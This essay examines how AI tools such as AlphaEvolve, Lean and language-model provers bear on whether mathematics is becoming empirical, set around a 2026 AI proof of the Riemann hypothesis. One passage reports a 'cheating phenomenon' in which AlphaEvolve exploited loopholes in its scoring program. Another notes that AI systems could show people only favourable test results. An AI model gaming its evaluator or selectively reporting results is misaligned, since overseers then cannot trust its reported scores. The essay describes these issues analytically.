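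Farmer wrote to rebut published arguments against the hypothesis, including those in Aleksandar Ivić's *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*. But both were cautious about numerical evidence. Ivić called it perhaps the most important concrete reason for believing the hypothesis, but advised great care in relying on such evidence. Farmer wrote that it had led people to mistaken ideas, such as that the zeta function is largest where the gap between zeros is unusually wide. This is true as far as computers have checked, but he argued that it is false higher up.

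### Why tested numbers are a poor sample

Gottlob Frege, the nineteenth-century logician, gave a general reason to be suspicious of evidence from tested cases in mathematics. A chemist who measures the melting point of one piece of pure copper can expect the next piece to behave the same way, because where and when she measures it makes no difference. But a number's place in the series affects its properties, so 7 is prime and 8 is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege thought it natural for mathematicians to prefer a proof to inductive support whenever they can get a proof.

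The philosopher Alan Baker (2007) added an argument about size in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, using Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. However far people test the conjecture, they test only relatively small numbers, and infinitely many larger ones remain. Pollsters who could interview only the residents of one street would have a similar problem. Baker concluded that the successful cases gave no support at all to the general claim.

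Baker (2024), in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, still thinks the sample is biased towards small numbers, but now holds that this bias makes the evidence stronger. Special properties and borderline cases are more common among small numbers, so a false generalisation is likely to fail early, and a generalisation that survives has passed a severe test.

Large even numbers have many more chances to satisfy Goldbach's conjecture than small ones. There are 2 ways to write 10 as a sum of two primes, 6 ways to write 100, 28 ways to write 1,000 and 5,402 ways to write a million. An exception would therefore most likely have turned up already, among the small numbers. An answer on AskPhilosophers recommends this kind of argument from probability, because testing more cases successfully would not help much by itself.

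Pólya's claim does not fit at all, because its small cases were the easy ones. The waves that eventually break the pattern line up only at large numbers. The same is true of Mertens's total and the prime estimate. So Baker was wrong in 2007 to give tested cases no weight, but his new view also seems too general. Whether small numbers are a severe test depends on the conjecture, and judging that requires some theory of where exceptions would occur, which a count of successes doesn't supply.

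### Reasons for confidence other than counting

Mathematicians had such theories for the Riemann hypothesis. *Three Lectures on the Riemann Zeta-Function* lists the computed zeros as only one of several kinds of evidence. Mathematicians had proved that there are no zeros in a region beside the line with real part 1, though this region narrows with height. They had also proved that a positive proportion of the zeros lie on the line the hypothesis predicts, and had proved analogous hypotheses about other zeta functions. Unlike computed zeros, these results cover infinitely many zeros or explain why something like the hypothesis should be true.

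In the months before Alpöge's announcement, this evidence improved quickly. *突发！Claude黎曼猜想最大突破，已被人类数学家验证* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the proportion of zeros proved to be on the line had risen by only 0.8 percentage points in 37 years, to about 41.6%. In August 2026 Claude proved that the proportion is more than two-thirds. The number theorist Youness Lamzouri then found a shorter and stronger proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October AI also proved that a strip of constant width beside the line with real part 1 contains no zeros. These theorems still allowed up to a third of the zeros to be off the line.

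Reasoning can also count against a statement that has passed every test. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published AKS, a method that always determines whether a number is prime in a reasonable time. The method could be made faster if a conjecture of Agrawal's were true. Volunteers lent their computers to a search for counterexamples that ran from 2010 to 2020 and found none. But Carl Pomerance and Hendrik Lenstra had already given an informal argument that there are infinitely many. Someone who knew only about the search would probably believe the conjecture, but would probably stop believing it after learning of the argument.

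It can therefore be rational to be confident in a statement without a proof. In *along with the eggs are there sets of eggs in the fridge*, an interview with the philosophy magazine 3:16 AM, Alexander Paseau complains that a mathematician will look at you strangely if you wonder whether we already know Goldbach's conjecture, and will point out that nobody has proved it. "That attitude strikes me as wrong", he says. He has a point, since people know many things outside mathematics on weaker evidence. But in number theory it is unusually hard to judge how strong the evidence is. After Pólya's claim had held in 906 million cases, nobody could have given a well-founded probability that it would fail.

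### A test with a known chance of error

For one kind of question, mathematicians can put a number on the strength of the evidence. The Miller–Rabin test, named after Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, checks whether a large number is prime without looking for its factors. It builds on Pierre de Fermat's theorem that if p is an odd prime, then 2 to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Some composite numbers (numbers with factors other than 1 and themselves) also meet this condition. The smallest is 341, which is 11 × 31.

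Miller and Rabin's test adds a second fact. When we divide by an odd prime p, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and p − 1. Here is one round of the test on 341:

1. Subtract 1 and take out the factors of 2, which gives 340 = 4 × 85.
2. Choose a number below 341 at random, called the base. Suppose it is 2.
3. Find the remainder of 2⁸⁵ on division by 341. It is 32. If it had been 1 or 340, then 341 would have passed this round.
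4. Square the 32. The result, 1,024, is 3 × 341 + 1, so the remainder is 1. If it had been 340, then 341 would also have passed.
5. For a prime, only 1 and 340 could have a square that leaves 1. Since 32 does too, 341 is not prime.

A failure like this one proves that the number is composite, but a pass does not prove that it is prime. If we had chosen 4 as the base, the remainder in step 3 would have been 1, and 341 would have passed. It passes with 50 of the 340 possible bases, or about 15%.

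Rabin proved that every odd composite number, however large, passes the test for at most a quarter of the bases. If we choose the bases independently and at random, the probability that such a number passes two rounds is at most 1/16, and the probability that it passes 40 is at most (1/4)⁴⁰, or about 8 in 10²⁵.

That is the chance that a composite number passes, which differs from the chance that a number that has passed is composite. The latter also depends on how common primes are. Among numbers with about 100 digits, roughly 1 in 230 is prime. If we pick such a number at random and it passes 40 rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about 2 in 10²². Software that makes encryption keys routinely relies on such tests.

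Frege's and Baker's objections don't apply here, because the sample consists of bases, and the person running the test can choose them at random from the whole range. Rabin's theorem then gives the rate at which the test will go wrong. The theorem cannot guarantee that the bases were random, because that depends on the device or person that chose them. The evidence that the number is prime is therefore inductive and partly empirical.

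### Whether mathematicians should accept such evidence

In 1997 Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason, meaning one related to finding the truth, to reject this kind of evidence. They accept long proofs in which the risk of an overlooked mistake is far greater than 8 in 10²⁵. If they want to believe truths and avoid falsehoods, it seems odd to accept such proofs but refuse a safer method. Fallis looked for another goal of inquiry that proofs serve and probabilistic tests don't, but he didn't find one. He concluded that the refusal must have another explanation, such as custom.

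The certainty of a correct proof doesn't help a mathematician decide which method to trust, because she never has more than good grounds for thinking that a proof is correct. A better reason to distinguish the two methods is that they go wrong in different ways. A failed proof contains a bad step that someone can find, as Heawood did in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, but when a composite number passes 40 rounds of a primality test, every calculation may be right.

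Kenny Easwaran made a related point in 2009. He proposed that mathematicians want proofs to be *transferable*, so that any expert in the field can become convinced of the result just by working through the text, without having to trust the author. A report of 40 rounds of Miller–Rabin isn't transferable. The composite number 341 passes the test for 50 bases, so a dishonest author could print 40 of them, with every calculation, and announce that 341 is almost certainly prime. A reader could check each line without finding a mistake. To be convinced, she would have to trust that the author chose the bases at random, because she can't check that from the report.

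She could choose some bases of her own and run the test again. That would give her excellent new evidence, but the next reader would have to do the same. Easwaran's answer doesn't refute Fallis about a single inquirer, since someone who ran the test herself is justified in believing the result. But it explains why a community might still keep such results out of its journals, since its members need to build on the work of people they have never met.

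Transferability matters more when AI systems do the searching, because they can make many attempts and show people only the best one. A proof is just as valid if Claude produced a million failed arguments before finding it, but this kind of selection can ruin the evidence from a probabilistic test. A composite number has at most 1 chance in 1,024 of passing five random rounds, yet a system that tried thousands of composite numbers could easily find some that pass.

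No expert could be convinced by reading 17 million lines of Lean, so the Riemann proof is transferable only if the expert may use a proof checker. If that is allowed, the proof transfers well, because an expert who runs a checker doesn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude.

### Zeilberger's theorems with a price

Long before Cutts compared mathematics to astronomy, Doron Zeilberger wrote in *Theorems for a Price* (1993) that the computer was already doing to mathematics what the telescope had done to astronomy. He predicted a period of "semi-rigorous mathematics" in which theorems would carry price tags. He imagined a paper from about 2100 whose summary would say that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999, and that settling the matter completely would cost $10 billion.

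Zeilberger based the forecast on his work with Herbert Wilf on identities, statements that one formula always equals another. They had found a method by which a computer can prove any identity in a large class. The computer does this by showing that a big system of equations has a solution. The equations contain symbols such as n, and the computer can solve them much faster if we replace n with a particular number. A random system with more equations than unknowns usually has no solution, so if this system has one for several values of n, the identity is very probably true. Zeilberger thought that completing the proof would be a waste of money unless the identity was known to imply the Riemann hypothesis.

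If theorem A costs p to prove completely and theorem B costs q, a theorem that depends on both would cost p + q. Zeilberger didn't give a similar rule for combining the probabilities, which is a serious omission. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) points to the problem of error amplification. If a result depends on 10,000 others, each with an independent probability of 0.99999, the chance that they are all true is only about 90%. Mathematicians can build deductive proofs on one another without this loss, as long as each proof is correct.

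George Andrews, who admired and used the Wilf–Zeilberger method, published a reply in 1994, which Zeilberger's web page for *Theorems for a price* lists as "The death of proof? semi-rigorous mathematics? you've got to be kidding". Andrews saw no evidence in Zeilberger's achievements that mathematics was about to give up rigour. To make the case, he said, Zeilberger would have to produce identities that his computer had discovered, that mattered to mathematicians outside the study of identities, and that were too complicated for his own method to prove. The journalist John Horgan had just published an article in *Scientific American* called "The Death of Proof". Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, recalls that it called Wiles's new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem possibly a "splendid anachronism". The article brought the magazine one of the largest volumes of angry mail in its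 history.

Zeilberger later came close to meeting Andrews's last condition. *A Proof of George Andrews' and Dave Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* (2008), which he wrote with two colleagues, dealt with a formula for counting certain symmetrical stacks of cubes. They reduced the conjecture to a finite calculation that was too big for the computers and algorithms of the time. They had strong evidence of how it would come out, and they asked "why bother?" They thought better machines would probably do the calculation easily in twenty years.

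In *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be* (2017), Zeilberger recalls that journals rejected the semi-rigorous version of a proof, and that he and his colleagues found a way to complete it about a year later. Andrews gladly accepted the complete version for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Zeilberger tells the story as an example of fanaticism, because the main ideas were already in the first version. But it also shows how quickly a complete proof can come within reach. By waiting, mathematicians got a theorem that doesn't need a probability attached.

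### What cheaper proofs change

Zeilberger's argument assumes that complete proofs will remain much more expensive than near-certainty. In 2026, formal proofs became much faster to produce. Early in the year, Klowden and Tao estimated that translating an ordinary proof into a formal language takes five to ten times as long as writing it. In September, 凤凰网 reports, an AI system from the company Axiom formalised Lamzouri's new proof about the zeros within a few hours. By the end of November there was a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to decide whether twelve trillion zeros and a few strong partial results were enough evidence to accept it.

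This counts against the forecast so far, though 2100 is a long way off. AI has given mathematicians proofs of the statements they most wanted to know about, when it might have led them to publish well-supported guesses instead. Publishing a guess is less attractive when a machine may find the proof next month than when a proof would have taken decades.

But guesses are getting easier to produce too, and Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to need rules for citing unproved guesses made by AI systems. Zeilberger's argument depends on how much more effort a proof takes than a guess. Primality testing suggests that if the difference is large enough, people may forgo proof even when it is practical. AKS has been available since 2002, and there are faster ways to prove that a particular number is prime, yet programmers still use Miller–Rabin because it is quicker and its risk of error is negligible.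 They need a prime for one encryption key, and no later theorem will depend on it.

Zeilberger had a second argument, which cheap proofs don't weaken. *The Method(!) of "Guess and Check"* (2015) predicts that within fifty years at most, mathematicians will be able to do without fully rigorous proofs. It calls Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem "relatively trivial" because people managed to prove them at all. In this view, even computers will never find proofs of really deep statements. Gödel's work supports part of this, since it implies that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs, but it doesn't show whether mathematicians will care about those theorems. In 1993 Zeilberger expected people to consider the Riemann hypothesis trivial in two hundred years, and a computer-checked proof arrived after thirty-three. If AI systems encounter important questions that they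 can answer with great confidence but never with a proof, mathematicians will have to choose between Fallis's advice and Easwaran's.

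## How AI makes mathematical research more experimental

Mathematicians could put off that choice and still become experimenters, because an experiment can suggest a theorem that someone then proves. To judge the claim about practice, we need evidence about how they find their results.

Mathematicians were finding conjectures by experiment long before computers. Yang-Hui He's *Mathematics: The Rise of the Machines* (2025) gives the example of Gauss, who was sixteen when his tables of primes suggested that the density of primes near x is about 1/log x. This rule predicts about 137 primes between 1,000 and 2,000 and about 109 between 9,000 and 10,000, close to the true counts of 135 and 112. Gauss couldn't prove it. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved it in 1896, a century later, using a theory of complex functions that didn't exist when Gauss was a boy.

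Gauss had to spot the pattern in the tables himself. Programs that produce conjectures date back to the late 1980s, and in 2017 researchers began training neural networks on mathematical data. AI systems can now also choose which examples to try.

### Searching for constructions with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects that score well on a given measure. It succeeded the program that found the cap set with 512 points. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

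They explain the method with a puzzle about graphs. Take 50 points and join some pairs with lines, so that no three points form a triangle and no four form a closed loop. How many lines can we draw? An ordinary search starts with a random graph, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps the changes that improve the score. AlphaEvolve makes its changes to programs instead:

1. A person writes an *evaluator*, a program that gives every candidate a score. Here the score is the number of lines, with a penalty for each triangle or four-point loop.
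2. The search begins with a few simple programs that produce graphs.
3. A language model rewrites some of the programs that have scored well so far.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores their graphs, and the best of them go into the next round.

Searching for programs that generate graphs can work better than searching for graphs directly, because many of the best graphs have a short description in code, which decent graphs often lack. For harder problems, each program is a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A call to the language model takes a lot of computing, but one call can start a search that uses little computing to go through millions of candidates.

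One of the 67 problems shows what a successful search can establish. Suppose two numbers are drawn independently from the same probability distribution on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 and added. The problem is to make the peak in the distribution of the sum as low as possible. If every number in the interval is equally likely, the peak has height 2. A lopsided distribution lowers it to π/2, about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible. Before AlphaEvolve, they had found a distribution that lowers it to 1.50992 and proved that none could lower it below 1.28. Any distribution with a peak under 1.50992 sets a new record and proves that a lower peak is possible as soon as someone calculates its peak correctly, even if the search that found it was haphazard.

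AlphaEvolve beat the old record on this problem. Across all 67 problems, it matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. Georgiev and colleagues list the problems where the system fell short. They think it is good at finding results that someone could already have found, given time to combine standard ideas in the right way, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

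A search of this kind is only as good as its evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system got high scores by exploiting loopholes. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tests it at only a thousand points. A program can then score well with a function that is negative between those points. Experimental scientists have the same trouble with artefacts, which are results that come from the measuring procedure rather than the thing being measured. The researchers had to build a better evaluator, much as experimenters have to improve a faulty measuring procedure.

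### From a pattern to a Lean proof

The answer to the graph puzzle is a single object, but other problems require a construction that works for infinitely many sizes, and no evaluator can test them all. One example is the Kakeya problem over finite fields. It is set in a p × p × p grid of points, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around so that p counts as 0. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find how few points such a set needs.

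AlphaEvolve proposed recipes, and the evaluator scored each one by the size of the sets it produced for many large primes. Deep Think, another Google system, then looked for a formula for the size and a proof of it. One recipe works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and gives a set of

> p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. When p is 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The researchers compared such formulas with the sizes they had counted for several primes. A match gave them "some confidence" that Deep Think's proof was correct. When they wanted to be certain, they had a third system, AlphaProof, turn the proof into Lean, which it managed in one instance.

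In four dimensions, the last two steps failed. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave only an approximate size, so there was no exact formula to compare with the counts. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

The three-dimensional case is more relevant to the claim that mathematics is becoming a science, because observation helped to justify a result as well as to find it. The team had found so many recipes that checking every proof by hand would have been tedious, so they tested the proofs against data. The tests played only a modest part in the justification, since a wrong proof can end in a right formula, and the researchers didn't treat a match at several primes as a substitute for proof.

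### Twenty-two million implications

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project that Tao had launched in September 2024 to study *magmas*. A magma is any collection of objects with a rule, written ◇, that combines any two of them into one. Whole numbers with addition are a magma. So is the game of rock, paper, scissors, if combining two different moves gives the winner and combining a move with itself gives that same move.

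A law is an equation that holds for every choice of objects, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use ◇ at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the project sought to determine whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

Rock, paper, scissors answers one of them. It obeys the commutative law, since paper beats rock whichever player shows it. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock. So the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, under which the brackets make no difference. Proving that one law does imply another requires an argument about all magmas. For example, the law x = y ◇ z makes every object equal to y ◇ z, so there can be only one object, and then every other law holds as well. In all, 1,496 of the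 laws allow only one object.

About 37% of the implications, or 8.2 million, were true. Contributors had to prove only 10,657 of them directly, because the rest followed from these, just as A implies C if A implies B and B implies C. Automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs using fixed logical rules, could find enough of the direct proofs very quickly.

The 13.9 million false implications were harder. Computers tried small magmas by brute force, then families of magmas with simple formulas. A single magma could refute many implications at once. Perhaps two dozen implications each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months to refute and formalise, and its Lean proof is more than 4,000 lines long.

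Human moderators could not have checked twenty million answers from volunteers, so everyone submitted their work in Lean, which let strangers build on each other's programs without having to trust them. By 14 April 2025, all 22 million questions had formally proved answers.

The project is organised like a large physics collaboration, with dozens of people and many machines each working on part of the problem. Its main results are all deductive, however, and the experimental findings were by-products. Mathematicians already knew that every finite magma obeying the "central groupoid" law has a square number of objects. In the finite magmas the project found that obey a weaker law, the number was always a square or twice a square. Nobody in the project could prove that this always holds, so Bolan and colleagues report it as an observation.

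The contributors also couldn't prove or refute one implication for finite magmas (or its mirror image), and they tentatively conjecture that it is false. Most of the project's automation came from brute-force searches and conventional theorem provers, so this way of working doesn't depend on language models, though they can make it available to more people.

### Who does the experimenting

Veríssimo expects people to do the experiments and machines to do the proofs. In the Kakeya work, however, machines did most of both. The researchers chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and gave the system advice that made a great difference.

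One experiment looked for Nikodym sets in a square grid with q points on each side. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the goal is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q × √q points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q × log q. When the researchers told it that the larger number was possible, but not how to reach it, it soon came close and eventually matched it. Georgiev and colleagues add that experts in a problem always got better results from the system than non-experts did, so people still had skilled work to do, mostly in designing the experiments.

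This may have been a passing stage. Klowden and Tao expected people to concentrate on experiments because machines learn most easily where a program can score the result. But a program can also score the results of AlphaEvolve's searches, so machines should get good at those as well. Newer systems may also need experiments less. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) notes that OpenAI's general-purpose models have resolved many Erdős problems, and that its Astra model resolved or advanced ten long-standing ones. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that a language model can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. Someone who can get a proof that quickly has less reason to spend a week collecting numerical evidence first.

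When answers take little effort to get, people can ask more questions out of curiosity, which is much of what Veríssimo means by experimenting. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to use AI to explore a fast-growing body of mathematics and make sense of what AI produces. They also propose AI-assisted research labs, in which people think together and check the machines' output carefully.

### How many papers use AI

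Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. De Bie's *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) examines all 152 papers posted in two fields over five days in mid-September. In 53 of them (35%), the authors reported using AI for the mathematics. Eight more mentioned only other uses, such as language editing, six stated that no AI was used, and 85 had no statement.

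Part of the rise between April and August may be due to more disclosure, and the pressure to disclose is growing. De Bie wrote to each paper's authors to ask for a statement, and the publisher Springer plans to require one from all new submissions. But many of the 85 papers without a statement may have involved AI too, so he thinks his figure of about a third is probably too low.

The figures also don't show how much of this use is experimental. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he asks language models for references, explanations, code, suggestions, counterexamples and proofs. Looking for counterexamples is an experiment, but asking for proofs or references isn't. It would help if more authors followed De Bie's advice to state which model they used, for which lemma, and whether it was for exploring, proving or reviewing. De Bie compares such a statement to a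 methodology section. Pure mathematicians have rarely needed one, because a reader who can follow a proof doesn't have to know how the author found it.

### Proofs as data

AI has also made a new kind of experiment possible, in which the proofs are the data. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a separate copy of the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite: Euclid's postulates, common notions, definitions and earlier propositions. It didn't receive Euclid's proof.

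The researchers then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. They measured similarity by dividing the number of items that both proofs cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with 0.37 for an Opus proof and the human one. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of the human ones. Li and colleagues call Opus's style "building from the ground up".

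Proofs by different models were generally closer to each other than to Euclid's. This is better evidence of a shared AI style than the similarity among one model's own proofs, which is to be expected. The evidence about human style is weaker because it comes from one book. The researchers also told the models to list everything they used, while Euclid's text relies on many definitions without citing them. This could explain part of the gap between 40% and 13%, but it can't easily explain all of it, because the models also reached further back when the researchers counted only citations of earlier propositions. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer later, established results made almost no difference.

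This study was empirical in the ordinary sense, with a sample, repeated runs and a comparison group. But its findings are about language models. It gave no one a new reason to believe Euclid's propositions, which already had proofs. If an "empirical science of mathematics" means observing how machines prove things, that science has begun, but it has not made geometry any more empirical.

### How far the telescope comparison goes

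Cutts's comparison of mathematics with astronomy can be more exact, because AlphaEvolve and Lean correspond to a telescope in different ways. A mathematician might rely on AlphaEvolve to find something or on Lean to check it.

| | Telescope | AlphaEvolve | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | mirrors and a camera | a language model and an evaluator | a kernel running on a computer |
| Observation | an image | a construction and its score | a report that the kernel accepts or rejects a proof |
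| Replication | another look, perhaps with another telescope | another search, or a second calculation of the score | another checker reading the same file |
| Why results might vary | the air, the camera, changes in the sky | random choices during the search | a bug or a hardware fault |

The last row shows the first important difference. Yang-Hui He points out that mathematical data have no statistical error. An astronomer has to separate the light of a faint star from disturbances in the air and the camera, but there are 78,498 primes below a million however often we count them. AlphaEvolve's results vary from run to run, and in one test Georgiev and colleagues averaged 100 runs to see how quickly it broke the record for the sum of two numbers. But that average measured AlphaEvolve's speed, not the lowest possible peak, which is the same in every run.

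Replication is also easier in mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues concede that randomness may make their searches harder to reproduce, though they expect anyone who runs enough of them to get the same results. For most purposes, nobody needs to repeat the searches. Anyone can confirm a record by recalculating the score of the published construction, whereas an astronomer needs further observations to confirm a new comet.

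There is no such simple check for an argument that a language model writes in ordinary prose. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find mistakes in promising arguments, then reads the arguments critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors aren't independent. The Euclid study gives some support for this. After two experts had reviewed the proofs, 26 of the 1,395 that Opus wrote over three runs counted as faulty. If errors had been independent across runs, we would expect about 0.5 propositions to have gone wrong in two runs, but four did. The sample is small, and some propositions are harder than others, but the result is a reason not to treat a second run of the same model as a fully independent check.

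The biggest difference between a telescope and a computer is that people can sometimes check a computer's output without trusting the computer. If a computer finds a magma that refutes an implication, someone who distrusts computers can confirm the result by working through the magma's table with a pencil. The table is then a proof, however it was found. Someone who distrusts telescopes can't confirm from a photograph that Saturn has rings. Nobody can check the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof by hand, so the comparison with a telescope fits best where the output is too long for people to check. This is the same point as the earlier claim about justification.

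A failed search by AlphaEvolve is also much harder to interpret than a failed search with a telescope. When astronomers search part of the sky and find nothing, they can usually say how bright an object would have had to be for them to notice it. In the Nikodym experiment, anyone who had seen only AlphaEvolve's runs without the hint might have concluded that no better sets existed.

### Discovery and decision

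Defenders of the traditional view can accept nearly everything in these projects. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that pure mathematics is on the borderline of science and art but, unlike most sciences, "is not experimental". He could say that Gauss experimented too and that AI only speeds up such experiments. Experiment helps people discover theorems, but they still need a proof to establish whether a theorem is true.

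Both large projects support this reply. The Equational Theories Project didn't count an implication as settled until it had a Lean proof, and it left the pattern of squares and double squares as an observation even though no exception had turned up. This caution seems justified, given the misleading patterns in number theory. The AlphaEvolve team likewise treated a match between formula and data as a reason to take a proof seriously, but formalised or checked the proof when they wanted certainty.

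The reply is less convincing as a description of everything mathematicians need to know. They also have to decide which problems to attempt and when to give up, and they usually can't prove that a problem is hard. Georgiev and colleagues suggest running tools like AlphaEvolve on large classes of conjectures and labelling the ones on which the tools fail as "AlphaEvolve-hard". The label would be an empirical and provisional finding, because a better hint or a newer model could overturn it. Mathematicians have always made these judgements from experience, mostly their own and their teachers', but with AI they could base them on thousands of recorded attempts.

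## Whether a proof must be understood

Anyone who says that experiments suggest theorems and proofs establish them is treating the Riemann proof like any other proof. Many mathematicians are unwilling to do that because nobody understands the proof. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

A small puzzle shows how knowing that something is true differs from knowing why. Cut two opposite corner squares off a chessboard and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. A computer can try every arrangement and report that none works. If the program missed nothing, its search proves that the task is impossible. There is also a much shorter proof:

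> Every domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each colour. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

Both proofs are deductive, but someone who has followed the colouring argument can see at once that the task is also impossible on a ten-by-ten board, or with any other two squares of the same colour missing. Someone who has only the result of the search would have to run the program again for every new case.

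### Understanding as the aim of mathematics

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought mathematicians mainly wanted this kind of understanding. He argued this in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), a reply to Jaffe and Quinn's proposal for a speculative branch of the subject. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that he began by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, refusing to start with the obvious question of how they prove theorems. In a passage that Tao quotes, Thurston measured success by whether the work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

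Thurston thought the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted a proof they could understand, even though they knew the theorem was true. He thought doubts about the computer had little to do with it. This can't be the full explanation, since Appel's older listeners did doubt the computer. But it explains why Thomassen still wants a proof that doesn't use a computer, decades after Gonthier's formal proof removed most of the reasons for doubt.

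Thurston also described how, as a young man, he quickly proved several striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to stay out of it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He didn't think the interesting questions had run out. His papers were hard to read, and he came to believe that he had given people answers when they wanted understanding. This is one man's reading of one episode, but it suggests that producing many proofs quickly can drive mathematicians out of a field, even when a person writes the proofs.

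Oded Goldreich, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, accepts Thurston's aim but thinks people draw a wrong conclusion from it. In *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, he separates two uses of a proof: it can convince us that a claim is true, and it can help us understand the claim. When we need the square root of 5, we accept 2.2360679775 from a computer because being convinced is enough. With theorems, he says, we always want to understand as well. But a person who says "I don't believe this proof because I don't understand it" has confused the two uses. Nobody believes only what they understand, and most mathematicians use results in their research that they don't really understand.

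Goldreich's distinction is compatible with Ellenberg's view, since he said only that he didn't care whether a huge Lean proof existed. It is much harder to reconcile with the view that the Riemann hypothesis is still open. But "always" goes too far, because a number theorist who wants to remove the Riemann hypothesis as an assumption from a theorem needs only to know that the hypothesis is true.

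### Reasons that rest on nobody's word

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proof sets mathematics apart from the empirical sciences because it can pass on certainty in a way that evidence can't. For most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem had to understand the ideas that made it true, and could then share those ideas with other experts. Mathematicians often trust each other in practice, but a proof gives them reasons that don't depend on testimony, since in principle a person can check it alone.

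De Toffoli and Duede admit that this power is surprising, because ordinary proofs contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The usual explanation is that mathematicians could turn them into formal proofs if they had to, which makes the formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI formalisations may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

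This seems to rebut the claim that mathematics is becoming empirical, since an unread Lean file was never what set mathematics apart. But if mathematical knowledge differs from scientific knowledge because people can grasp and share the reasons, then belief in the Riemann hypothesis is now scientific rather than mathematical, because nobody has grasped the proof. De Toffoli and Duede can keep such beliefs out of mathematics only by excluding its most famous new theorem, at least until someone explains the proof. A supporter of the argument from unread proofs could accept all of this and add that the number of excluded theorems is growing.

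A proof can also meet one of their two requirements without meeting the other. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the Riemann proof without taking the word of Alpöge or Sutherland, but nobody learns its ideas by doing so. A readable proof can teach its ideas, but people may still have to take someone's word that it is correct. According to Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had spent months reviewing Masullo's 940 pages when the AI proof appeared. Everyone waiting for his verdict was relying on his word rather than checking the proof themselves.

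Duede had argued earlier, with Davey, that a transparent checker can give people a priori knowledge of a theorem whose proof they can't read. That view is mostly compatible with De Toffoli and Duede's. If Duede and Davey are right, we can know a priori from a computer search that the cut chessboard has no covering, and still lack the idea of counting colours. But De Toffoli and Duede also say that proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs, whereas on the earlier account a checker can justify a belief even if nobody grasps the proof.

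Perhaps proofs had to be intelligible only because people had no other way to find out whether they were correct, and checkers now provide one. This would make Duede's two positions consistent, but it would also mean that an unread proof can give a priori knowledge. The complaint that such a proof is unintelligible would then no longer show that it resembles empirical evidence, only that it lacks something else people want from proofs.

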